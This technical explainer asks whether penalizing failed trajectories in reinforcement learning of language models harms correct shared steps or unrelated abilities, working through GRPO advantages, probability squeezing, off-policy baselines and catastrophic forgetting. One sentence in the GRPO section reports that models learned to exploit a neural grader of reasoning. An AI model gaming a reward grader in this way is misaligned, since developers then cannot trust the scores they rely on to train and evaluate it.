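# Does penalizing failed trajectories damage a language model's other abilities?

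## How reinforcement learning penalizes a failed trajectory

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, and a program or a second model scores the attempt. An optimizer then changes the first model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A complete attempt, including the reasoning, any tool calls and the final answer, is called a trajectory. Developers use reinforcement learning after a model has learned language from a large body of text, mostly to improve its mathematics, programming and use of tools such as search engines.

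Penalizing failed trajectories makes a model less likely to repeat them, but it may also do harm. Most failed trajectories contain many correct steps, and the penalty discourages these along with the mistakes. It also changes weights that the model uses for abilities unrelated to the failure.

### Token probabilities, pretraining and finetuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of France is", a good model might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. To write, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

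$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine all these probabilities. Training changes $\theta$. No skill has its own set of weights, and the model uses largely the same ones to write a Python function and a letter of condolence.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in text drawn mainly from the web. The resulting base model does little but continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Finetuning is any training after pretraining. Its simplest form, supervised finetuning (SFT), applies the pretraining loss to example answers, which raises their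 probability. Reinforcement learning adds examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacks.

### The update

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program scored correctness by comparing final answers in mathematics with the known ones and by running test cases on code. A second reward checked whether the reasoning was inside the designated tags, but neither reward scored the reasoning itself.

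The score reaches the weights through the policy-gradient update ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training):

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of the attempt fastest. The advantage $A$ is how much better or worse the attempt scored than a baseline. The weights move along the gradient when $A$ is positive, which makes the attempt more likely, and in the opposite direction when $A$ is negative, which is called a negative update. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, and $A$ multiplies the whole sum. Text that a search engine or calculator returns adds nothing to the gradient because, as Lambert's derivation shows, the environment's responses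 do not depend on $\theta$.

Attempts are on-policy if they are sampled from the current model, and off-policy if they come from an older copy or a different model. In practice, the distinction isn't sharp. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, so by the last mini-batch the model had already changed slightly since generating the attempts.

### GRPO and its advantage

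R1-Zero's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier. It takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same prompt. For attempt $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

In a group of 8 attempts with 2 correct, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$ and each failure $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. If 6 attempts are correct instead, each correct attempt gets $+0.58$ and each of the two failures gets $-1.73$.

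| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formulas. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. So the penalty on a single failure is largest on prompts the model usually solves, where a failed attempt is presumably also most likely to be right in nearly every step.

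With a group baseline, the model receives no penalty on prompts that it always fails, because the update is zero when every response in a group gets the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. Under a plain reward of +1 or −1 with no baseline, training would lower the probability of all eight responses in a group of failures.

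The derivation in *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ and would shrink the example's advantages to 1.62 and −0.54. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes a larger change. It argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives questions different weights for no good reason, so its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. The failures in the example then get −0.25 with 2 correct and −0.75 with 6 correct, so the penalty is still larger on the easier prompt.

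GRPO also limits updates in two ways. The first restricts how far a single batch can move an attempt's probability. Once a failed attempt's probability has fallen below $1-\varepsilon$ times its old value, its gradient becomes zero until the next batch. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore allows a larger drop. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10. This made $1-\varepsilon$ negative, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the limit never took effect on failed attempts.

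The other brake is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the starting model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and the finetuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.51 with the starting model as $P$ and about 0.37 with the finetuned model as $P$, so the direction matters when comparing papers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the penalty on this divergence a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest one every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept the model close to a recent version of itself rather than to the starting model. Lambert says many later reasoning projects turn the penalty off entirely.

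### One failed trajectory, two questions

Suppose a model has to find what 37 replacement pumps will cost at the supplier's current price. It searches the supplier's catalogue, finds the right part number, and enters it in a correctly formatted call to a price-lookup tool, which returns 48 euros. The model then calculates 37 × 48 as 1,676 instead of 1,776, so it reports the wrong total and receives a reward of 0.

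If 2 of the 8 attempts at this prompt succeeded, −0.58 multiplies the gradient of every token the model wrote: the search query, the tool call, the wrong product and the closing sentence alike. If 6 succeeded, the multiplier is −1.73, again for all of them. Some implementations also divide by the length of the attempt, which makes the penalty per token smaller in long failures but leaves it uniform within each one. (An equal multiplier does not produce an equal fall in probability, since that also depends on how probable each token was.)

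This uniformity comes from scoring only the outcome and sharing one advantage across the attempt, which reinforcement learning does not require. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO was derived from, trains a second network to estimate the value of each position, so different tokens get different advantages. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO with process supervision, in which intermediate steps receive their own rewards and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps after it. This version could reward the correct search, but it needs a reliable way to grade steps. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural grader for R1-Zero's reasoning after seeing models learn to exploit such graders.

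Does the correct search in the pump trajectory therefore become less likely? Not necessarily, because the successes in the group push too. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update for one prompt equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the correct attempts and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the failed ones. Suppose all eight attempts open with the same search query, word for word. The two successes push it up by 2 × 1.73 and the six failures push it down by 6 × 0.58. Both come to 3.46, and the net push is zero. If one of the two successes had skipped the search and answered from memory, the balance would be 1.73 − 3.46 = −1.73, and the query would lose probability although it was correct. If both successes had searched and only three of the failures had, the query would gain.

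So the direct push on a correct step is downward only if the step was rarer among the group's successes than among its failures, which in a group of eight is partly luck. The cancellation between successes and failures also requires identical wording after identical text, and an implementation that does not weight attempts by length. Sampled attempts soon diverge, and after that the effect on a correct step depends on how similarly the network treats similar contexts, which has to be measured.

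The pump trajectory raises two questions, and they need separate answers.

- **Shared steps.** A shared step is a correct step or skill that appears in a failed trajectory without having caused the failure, like the search and the tool call above. Does training on such failures make the model worse at searching and calling tools?
- **Unrelated abilities.** An unrelated ability is one that the model had before finetuning and that the training task does not exercise. Translating Portuguese appears nowhere in the pump task. Does the model get worse at it anyway?

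The penalty acts directly on the tokens of the search query, whereas translation can suffer only if the update changes weights that translation also uses. This effect is called interference, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large. A model could stop calling the price tool and still know Portuguese, or the reverse. A few abilities are harder to classify. Grammatical English, for example, occurs in every trajectory, failed or not, so it belongs with the shared steps.

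### What would count as evidence

The most direct measure of a penalty's effect is token likelihood. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies a single GRPO update for one question, records the average change in log-probability of that question's correct answers, and resets the weights before the next question. This tests for likelihood displacement, in which penalizing wrong answers lowers the probability of right ones or keeps it from rising. The same procedure would work for one step of a trajectory, by comparing the probability of the correct tool call, after the same preceding text, before and after the update. It can detect effects far too small to show in behavior, so a measured drop may not matter. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 hardly matters for one call, but in a task that needs fifty correct calls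 in a row, it lowers the chance of getting all fifty right from about 61% to about 22%. A drop can also be harmless if the probability has moved from one good phrasing to another.

Behavioral measures avoid that ambiguity. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, estimate it by drawing $n$ answers to a problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this over problems:

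$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79. A study needs both metrics because they can move in opposite directions. If pass@1 falls while pass@k at large $k$ holds, the model can still produce the right answer but does so less often. If both fall, the right answer has become so rare that it doesn't appear even in hundreds of samples. For shared steps, a study should measure each step directly, for example by checking whether the tool call was valid, because the final score can improve even when the search gets worse.

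Researchers usually test unrelated abilities with benchmarks from outside the training task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) finetuned a small model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They then tested it on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, and counted any drop as forgetting. However, a lower score doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability. Lambert notes that prompt formatting alone can take a score from 60% to nearly zero. A model that has learned to put its answers in a box may fail a test that expects a bare letter, even if it still knows the answers.

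Brief retraining helps show whether finetuning has suppressed an ability or erased it. If a few dozen examples of the old task restore the old score, the ability was still in the weights but suppressed. If recovery takes about as long as training a model that had never learned the task, the ability was lost. Until the model is retrained, the distinction makes little difference to its users.

### Why a drop does not implicate the penalties

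Suppose a model's translation score drops five points after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The negative updates are one possible cause, but the positive updates changed the same parameters, and GRPO gives them the same total weight (3.46 up and 3.46 down in the example). Positive updates can do harm by themselves. When Zhu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model only on its successful attempts, its pass@1 improved, but its pass@k fell below the untrained model's for $k$ greater than 8.

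The amount of training and the choice of data also matter. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on reasoning tasks only, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports limited performance in writing and open-domain question answering, which DeepSeek attributes to the narrow focus of the training. R1-Zero started from a base model that had never had SFT, so it may have had little skill at those tasks to lose, and its limited performance may not be damage from penalties.

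Comparing reinforcement learning with SFT also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the methods differ in two ways, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, while SFT uses outside examples. Reinforcement learning also makes failed samples less likely, which SFT never does. If one method forgets less, either difference could be the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore varied the two separately, using four training objectives: on-policy and offline, each with and without negative examples.

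In a closer test, Deng and colleagues keep the algorithm but switch off the penalties by setting every negative advantage to zero. This removes half of the total absolute advantage, so the model may end up a different distance from its starting point. Success-only runs also have fewer usable attempts in each batch. A fair comparison has to hold fixed the number of updates, the accuracy reached on the new task or the KL divergence from the starting model, and the result can depend on which one is chosen. For example, if two runs have the same number of updates, one may learn more mathematics and lose more Portuguese for that reason alone.

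## Theory: what a penalty does to the model's output probabilities

A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, so any probability a penalty removes from one token goes to other tokens. Where it goes depends largely on how probable the penalized token was beforehand.

### One penalized token

The last layer of the network gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a number $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

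$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. For the penalized token $y$, the gradient of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. A negative update moves the logits against this gradient. With a step size $\eta$, which combines the learning rate and the size of the advantage, the changes are

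$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

The penalized token's logit falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$, and every other logit rises by $\eta$ times that token's own probability.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let $\eta = 1$, which is far larger than a real training step but makes the changes easy to see. Penalizing the most likely token changes the logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Multiplying each old probability by $e^{\Delta z}$ gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing these by their sum, 0.918, gives the new probabilities.

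| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Logit change when A is penalized | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Probability after | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Logit change when C is penalized | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Probability after | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Penalizing token A raises the probabilities of both B and C. When the penalty applies to C instead, B's logit rises by the same 0.3, but A's rises by twice as much, so A gains probability while B and C lose it.

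For small steps there is a simple rule for who gains. The change in $\log p_i$ is $\Delta z_i$ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes, and that average works out to $\eta(S - p_y)$, where $S = \sum_j p_j^2$. A blameless token therefore gains only if

$$p_i > S - p_y$$

Here $S$ is 0.46. Penalizing A sets the threshold at −0.14, which is below every token's probability. Penalizing C sets it at 0.36, which is below A's probability but above B's.

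B's loss does harm if B is the correct token. In the pump example, the model wrote 1,676 instead of 1,776, and we can treat each product as a single token. If 1,676 was a rare slip (C) and 1,776 was the most likely token (A), the penalty moves probability to the correct answer, as training should. But if 1,776 was B and a different wrong product was A, penalizing 1,676 makes that other wrong product more likely and the correct one less likely.

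The penalty falls directly on the tokens of the correct search query earlier in that trajectory. The factor $1-p_y$ protects those that already have a high probability. If a token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, the same step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the token's probability only to 0.9898, whereas token A fell from 0.60 to 0.44. So one update barely changes the probabilities of the brackets and field names that the model writes almost automatically in a tool call. It has more effect on real choices, such as whether to search the catalogue or answer from memory.

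### Plausible alternatives or the favorite?

Two accounts of how a penalty changes the logits seem to contradict each other. In the first, Zhu and colleagues derive the changes for training on failures alone and conclude that the penalty doesn't erase basic knowledge from pretraining, because near-certain tokens, such as those in common grammatical constructions, receive small updates. Penalizing a token raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, which favors alternatives that were already relatively likely. The updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

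Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" in which most of the probability removed from a penalized token goes to the model's most likely token, and other tokens may lose probability too. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, they prove that the penalized option always becomes less likely and the most likely of the remaining options always becomes more likely. What happens to the rest depends on the shape of the distribution. All the other options gain equally if it is uniform, but when one option holds nearly all the probability, every other option loses. The squeezing effect is stronger when the penalized option is less likely.

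They illustrated this with a classifier of 50 classes and a step size of 0.5. When all classes had probabilities around 0.02, penalizing one of them spread the probability it lost evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. Penalizing class 11, the most likely class, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10, the next most likely, and left the others almost unchanged. Penalizing class 42, which started at about 0.00001, raised the probability of class 11 by a large amount and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

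The two accounts agree on the mathematics. Zhu and colleagues analyze logits, and a rising logit means a rising probability when the penalized token was likely. Ren and Sutherland analyze probabilities and find the problem in cases where the penalized token was unlikely. Rows A and C of the table above give small examples of these two situations.

Zhu and colleagues analyze a loss that contains the token's probability, whereas the standard policy gradient uses its logarithm, so every logit change in their analysis has an extra factor of $p_y$. For token C, this shrinks the step to a tenth, and B would fall only from 0.300 to 0.298 instead of to 0.26. GRPO's steps don't shrink this way, because its loss divides a token's current probability by its probability at sampling time, which cancels the extra factor for a fresh sample. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to GRPO by considering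 clipping, the KL penalty and the advantages, but not this cancellation. Their reassuring result about near-certain tokens still holds, since $1-p_y$ appears in both versions. But when a failed trajectory contains a rare token, GRPO changes the logits much more than their formula implies.

### Why it matters where the failures come from

On-policy training penalizes tokens drawn from the current model, so it seldom penalizes rare ones. In the example, the model draws A six times as often as C. The average probability of a drawn token is $\sum_j p_j \cdot p_j$, which equals $S$, so the threshold $S - p_y$ that an unpenalized token's probability must exceed to rise is zero on average.

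In fact, penalizing every on-policy sample equally would have no average effect at all. Token $j$ comes up with probability $p_j$ and then loses $\eta$, while the other part of the update adds $\eta p_j$ on every draw, and the two cancel. If the samples come from another model that draws token $j$ with probability $\mu_j$, the average change becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_j] = \eta\,(p_j - \mu_j)$$

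When the training data comes from another model, penalties further reduce the probability of tokens that the current model already uses less than that model did, so the gap grows with each step. On-policy penalties fade because a token that has become very rare is rarely sampled and penalized again. A fixed dataset keeps presenting the same rejected token, and the push against it stays at full strength because $1-p_y$ approaches 1 as the token's probability $p_y$ approaches 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how, with rewards of +1 and −1, failures drive logits toward minus infinity and the model's behavior eventually degenerates without safeguards.

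Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real language models trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In its usual off-policy form, both answers come from a fixed dataset written by people or other models, so the model being trained may never have been likely to write either. The experiments used models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases not seen in training.

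During DPO, the rejected answers became less likely, as intended, but eventually so did the preferred answers and the paraphrases of both. The lost probability went to the tokens the model ranked highest. Ren and Sutherland measured this by adding up the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in a preferred answer. That sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). The top-ranked tokens need not form a good answer, and they suggest that this concentration of probability helps explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after such training.

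To test this explanation, they also gave one model SFT on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that DPO would penalize text the model was already likely to produce. During DPO, other answers lost probability more slowly than in the ordinary model. The model with extra SFT was slightly worse than the ordinary one before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred its answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude 3 Haiku in 60%. The result supports the squeezing explanation, but the extra SFT may have helped in other ways too, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

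For models that process images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO automatically weakens the update for pairs that the model separates well, but often not by enough to suppress the effect of these answers. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent".

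On-policy training makes harmful squeezing rarer but doesn't rule it out, because a long attempt can still contain many unlikely tokens. If one token in a hundred had a probability below 0.05 when the model chose it, a failed attempt of 5,000 tokens would include 50 penalties on unlikely tokens. Ren and Sutherland did not track on-policy DPO in their language models, so their contrast between on-policy and off-policy data is based on the classifier and the theory.

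### Setting the baseline for old samples

Large training runs inevitably use some off-policy data, because generating and scoring attempts is slow and developers want to use each batch more than once. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) study how strongly such training should penalize failures. They use REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with an advantage of $r - V$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is an adjustable baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, setting $V = 0$ ignores failures and amounts to SFT on the successes, while setting $V = 1$ ignores successes and only penalizes failures.

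On-policy, the choice of $V$ makes no difference to the average update, for the reason given above: an equal push on every sample cancels out. Off-policy, it determines where training ends up. Treat each complete answer $y$ as one option in a softmax. Let $\mu$ be the model that generated the samples, $V^\mu$ its average reward, and $\pi$ the model in training. The average change in the answer's logit is then proportional to

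$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big) \;-\; (V^\mu - V)\,\pi(y)$$

The left-hand term stays constant during training. When $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the right-hand term slows the growth of an answer's logit as that answer becomes more likely, and training can settle with several answers keeping some probability. At $V = V^\mu$ the right-hand term is zero, and the answer with the largest left-hand term ends up with all the probability, barring ties. When $V$ is above $V^\mu$, the right-hand term changes sign and pushes each answer's logit up in proportion to the answer's probability, which is the same self-reinforcing effect that produces squeezing.

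For example, suppose the older model gives a wrong answer half the time, one correct answer 30% of the time and a different correct answer 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.5. Arnal and colleagues' formula gives these end points:

| Baseline $V$ | Wrong answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

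All three baselines eliminate the wrong answer, but heavier penalties also eliminate a correct one. Losing that answer does no harm on this prompt, but Arnal and colleagues argue that such losses are dangerous for a language model, which needs varied answers to cope with many different problems. In their theory, a very low baseline makes learning much slower, so the lowest possible baseline isn't best either.

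The first test of the prediction used an artificial task with 100 options, in which the sampling policy's average reward was about 0.54. The trained policy kept many options when the baseline was just below that value, but only one once the baseline reached it. Repeating the procedure with fresh samples did not bring the lost options back.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. They replaced the model that generated the attempts only every 250 training steps, so the attempts came from a far more outdated model than in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, which made 16 updates per batch of attempts. The baseline was the mean reward of the eight attempts plus an offset. With an offset of zero, all seven repeated runs of the Llama model collapsed, losing their accuracy on both training and test problems. An offset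 of −0.1 made training stable, while positive offsets made the collapse happen sooner.

The correction is small. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean reward is −0.5, and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. The offset changes this to −0.4 and raises the advantage of each success from 1.5 to 1.6. The total upward weight rises from 3.0 to 3.2, and the total downward weight falls from 3.0 to 2.4. GRPO also subtracts the group mean, so its advantages balance exactly, which is the point of collapse in Arnal and colleagues' theory. Their theorem does not apply directly to GRPO, which has clipping and probability ratios that their algorithm lacks. In their off-policy comparison, the lowered baseline learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher accuracy, though they say firm conclusions need more testing.

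Lowering the baseline by $\beta$ weakens the penalty on failures, but it also adds $\beta \log \pi(y)$ to the objective for every sample, good or bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that this is ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of the older model's answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) also treats the offset as a form of SFT that keeps the model close to the data it learns from. Because a weaker penalty and a pull toward the older model are the same change here, the experiment can't establish that penalties caused the collapse or that weakening them prevented it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* adds that the usual stabilizers (early stopping, a baseline, a KL penalty toward the sampling model) all work by partly or fully ignoring failures, which limits how much a model can learn from old data.

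### From one step to a whole training run

The softmax derivation covers one penalty in one context and assumes that training can set the logits directly. Like that derivation, Ren and Sutherland's proof leaves out positive updates. They note that a positive update on the same preceding text counteracts the squeeze, but they have not worked out how the two interact in general.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that although a single penalty may move probability toward the model's most likely outputs, it doesn't follow that penalties keep doing so over thousands of steps, when positive updates are changing the model too. To test this, they took the answers that a model gave at the end of training and, at each of several earlier checkpoints, computed the gradient that would make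 those answers more likely. They then took the inner product of that gradient with the positive and negative parts of the training update separately. A positive inner product means that this part of the update was moving the model toward its final answers. The inner products matched the actual effect of single updates almost perfectly.

The role of the penalties varied with the training method:

- **Penalties alone.** Wang and colleagues trained two small Llama models to forget selected facts. The penalties pointed toward the final answers throughout, as the one-step accounts would suggest, although the alignment weakened over time.
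- **DPO.** On prompts like those in training, the positive updates did most of the steering. On related but different prompts, the positive updates led early and the penalties later, each opposing the final answers while the other led. Removing either part during the period when it pointed the wrong way made the model worse.
- **PPO and GRPO.** Positive updates consistently pointed toward the final answers and penalties pointed away from them. The two nearly cancelled. For GRPO, this held in function calling, simulated retail customer service and mathematics, with a different model for each.

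On-policy sampling alone doesn't explain the GRPO pattern, and the loss and the source of the feedback also seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on fresh samples from the current model, the positive and negative parts still swapped roles partway through. In one run where a student model learned from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own text, the penalties pointed toward the final answers throughout.

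Wang and colleagues interpret the opposing penalties in PPO and GRPO as sustaining exploration by keeping the model from settling too quickly on its current successes. The scores are also compatible with damage to steps that failed attempts share with good answers. A model's final answers presumably have much in common with its failed attempts, including correct steps and ordinary phrasing, so penalizing the failures could make good final answers less likely too. The probe measures movement toward or away from complete answers, so it can't be used to distinguish these explanations or to test whether squeezing occurs at individual tokens.

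They also tried adjusting the strength of the penalties during GRPO, choosing the settings on separate validation data. Average test scores over three runs improved on all three tasks, but the adjustments went in different directions. The penalties were 10% weaker throughout for mathematics. For retail service, they became up to 80% stronger as there were more groups in which every attempt succeeded. For function calling, they were periodically weaker by at most 0.1%, which seems too small to explain the improvement.

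## Theory: how training on one task disturbs or spares another

The softmax equations cover one context at a time, so they can't show how penalizing a wrong answer to a multiplication problem affects the model's Portuguese. Multiplication and translation share only the network's weights. Research on how training on one task affects another through shared weights began with networks of a few dozen units, long before language models.

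### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 facts involving the number two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of training on the second, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

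People forget more gradually than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, compare the two on a task where the learner memorizes a list of word pairs and then a second list that pairs the same words differently. People still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second, whereas the network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

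Networks forget this way because they store all the facts in one set of weights, which also lets them generalize from one fact to another. French and others reduced forgetting by making the internal activity patterns for different inputs overlap less, but the resulting networks tend to generalize less well. French's review also describes two results relevant to language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, although later work also found deeper losses. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained the network on random samples from a highly structured domain. Language models get a great deal of such pretraining, so the addition network is a poor guide to how abruptly they forget.

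McClelland and colleagues wanted to know how the brain learns new things without disrupting what it already knows. They took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly, and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, the network learned the new facts quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as flightless swimmers. Its answers about birds became much worse, while those about fish improved slightly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, learning took much longer but caused very little interference.

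The theory of complementary learning systems holds that fast and slow learning happen in different parts of the brain. The hippocampus records new experiences immediately. It then reinstates them many times in the neocortex, interleaved with other experience, and each repetition changes the neocortex's connections a little. Memories gradually stop depending on the hippocampus, a process called consolidation that can take 15 years or more. On this theory, consolidation is slow because rapid changes would damage knowledge already stored in the neocortex. The theory fits the amnesia that follows hippocampal damage, in which people lose recent memories but keep older ones. In two experiments, rats performed at chance if the damage came within a day of learning, and much better if it came later.

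Finetuning a language model on mathematics alone resembles the penguin-only condition.

### The change in an old task's loss

In the penguin experiment, one set of updates helped the answers about fish and hurt those about birds. A Taylor expansion shows when to expect each result. Let $L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be the loss on an old ability, for example minus the average log-probability of good Portuguese translations, so that lower is better. If training on something else moves the weights by $\Delta$, the old loss changes by

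$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \;\approx\; g_{\text{old}}^\top \Delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_{\text{old}}\,\Delta$$

The gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ points in the direction where the old loss rises fastest. The first-order term is the inner product of this gradient and the update, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The Hessian $H_{\text{old}}$ is the matrix of the old loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move.

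Ordinary training on a new task moves the weights against that task's gradient, so the first-order change in the old task's loss is $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the new task also improves the old one. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer between two examples as a positive inner product of their gradients and interference as a negative one. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) gives this inner product an expected value of zero when the tasks have no knowledge to transfer.

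In reinforcement learning, the update for one attempt is $\Delta = \eta A s$, where $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $A$ is the advantage. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \;\approx\; \eta A\, g_{\text{old}}^\top s \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 A^2\, s^\top H_{\text{old}}\, s$$

Reversing the advantage reverses the first term. It leaves the second unchanged, because $A$ appears there only as a square.

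When an old ability is at its optimum, the gradient of its loss is zero, so only the curvature term remains. *PLATE* (2026) argues that this term dominates forgetting when a well-trained model receives small updates. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) also keeps only the curvature term, with an error that shrinks with the cube of the step size. Under this approximation, a reward and a penalty of equal size on the same attempt do equal damage. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026), which compares two ways of computing updates, makes the underlying point that the loss on the old task depends on where the weights end up, whatever method moved them there.

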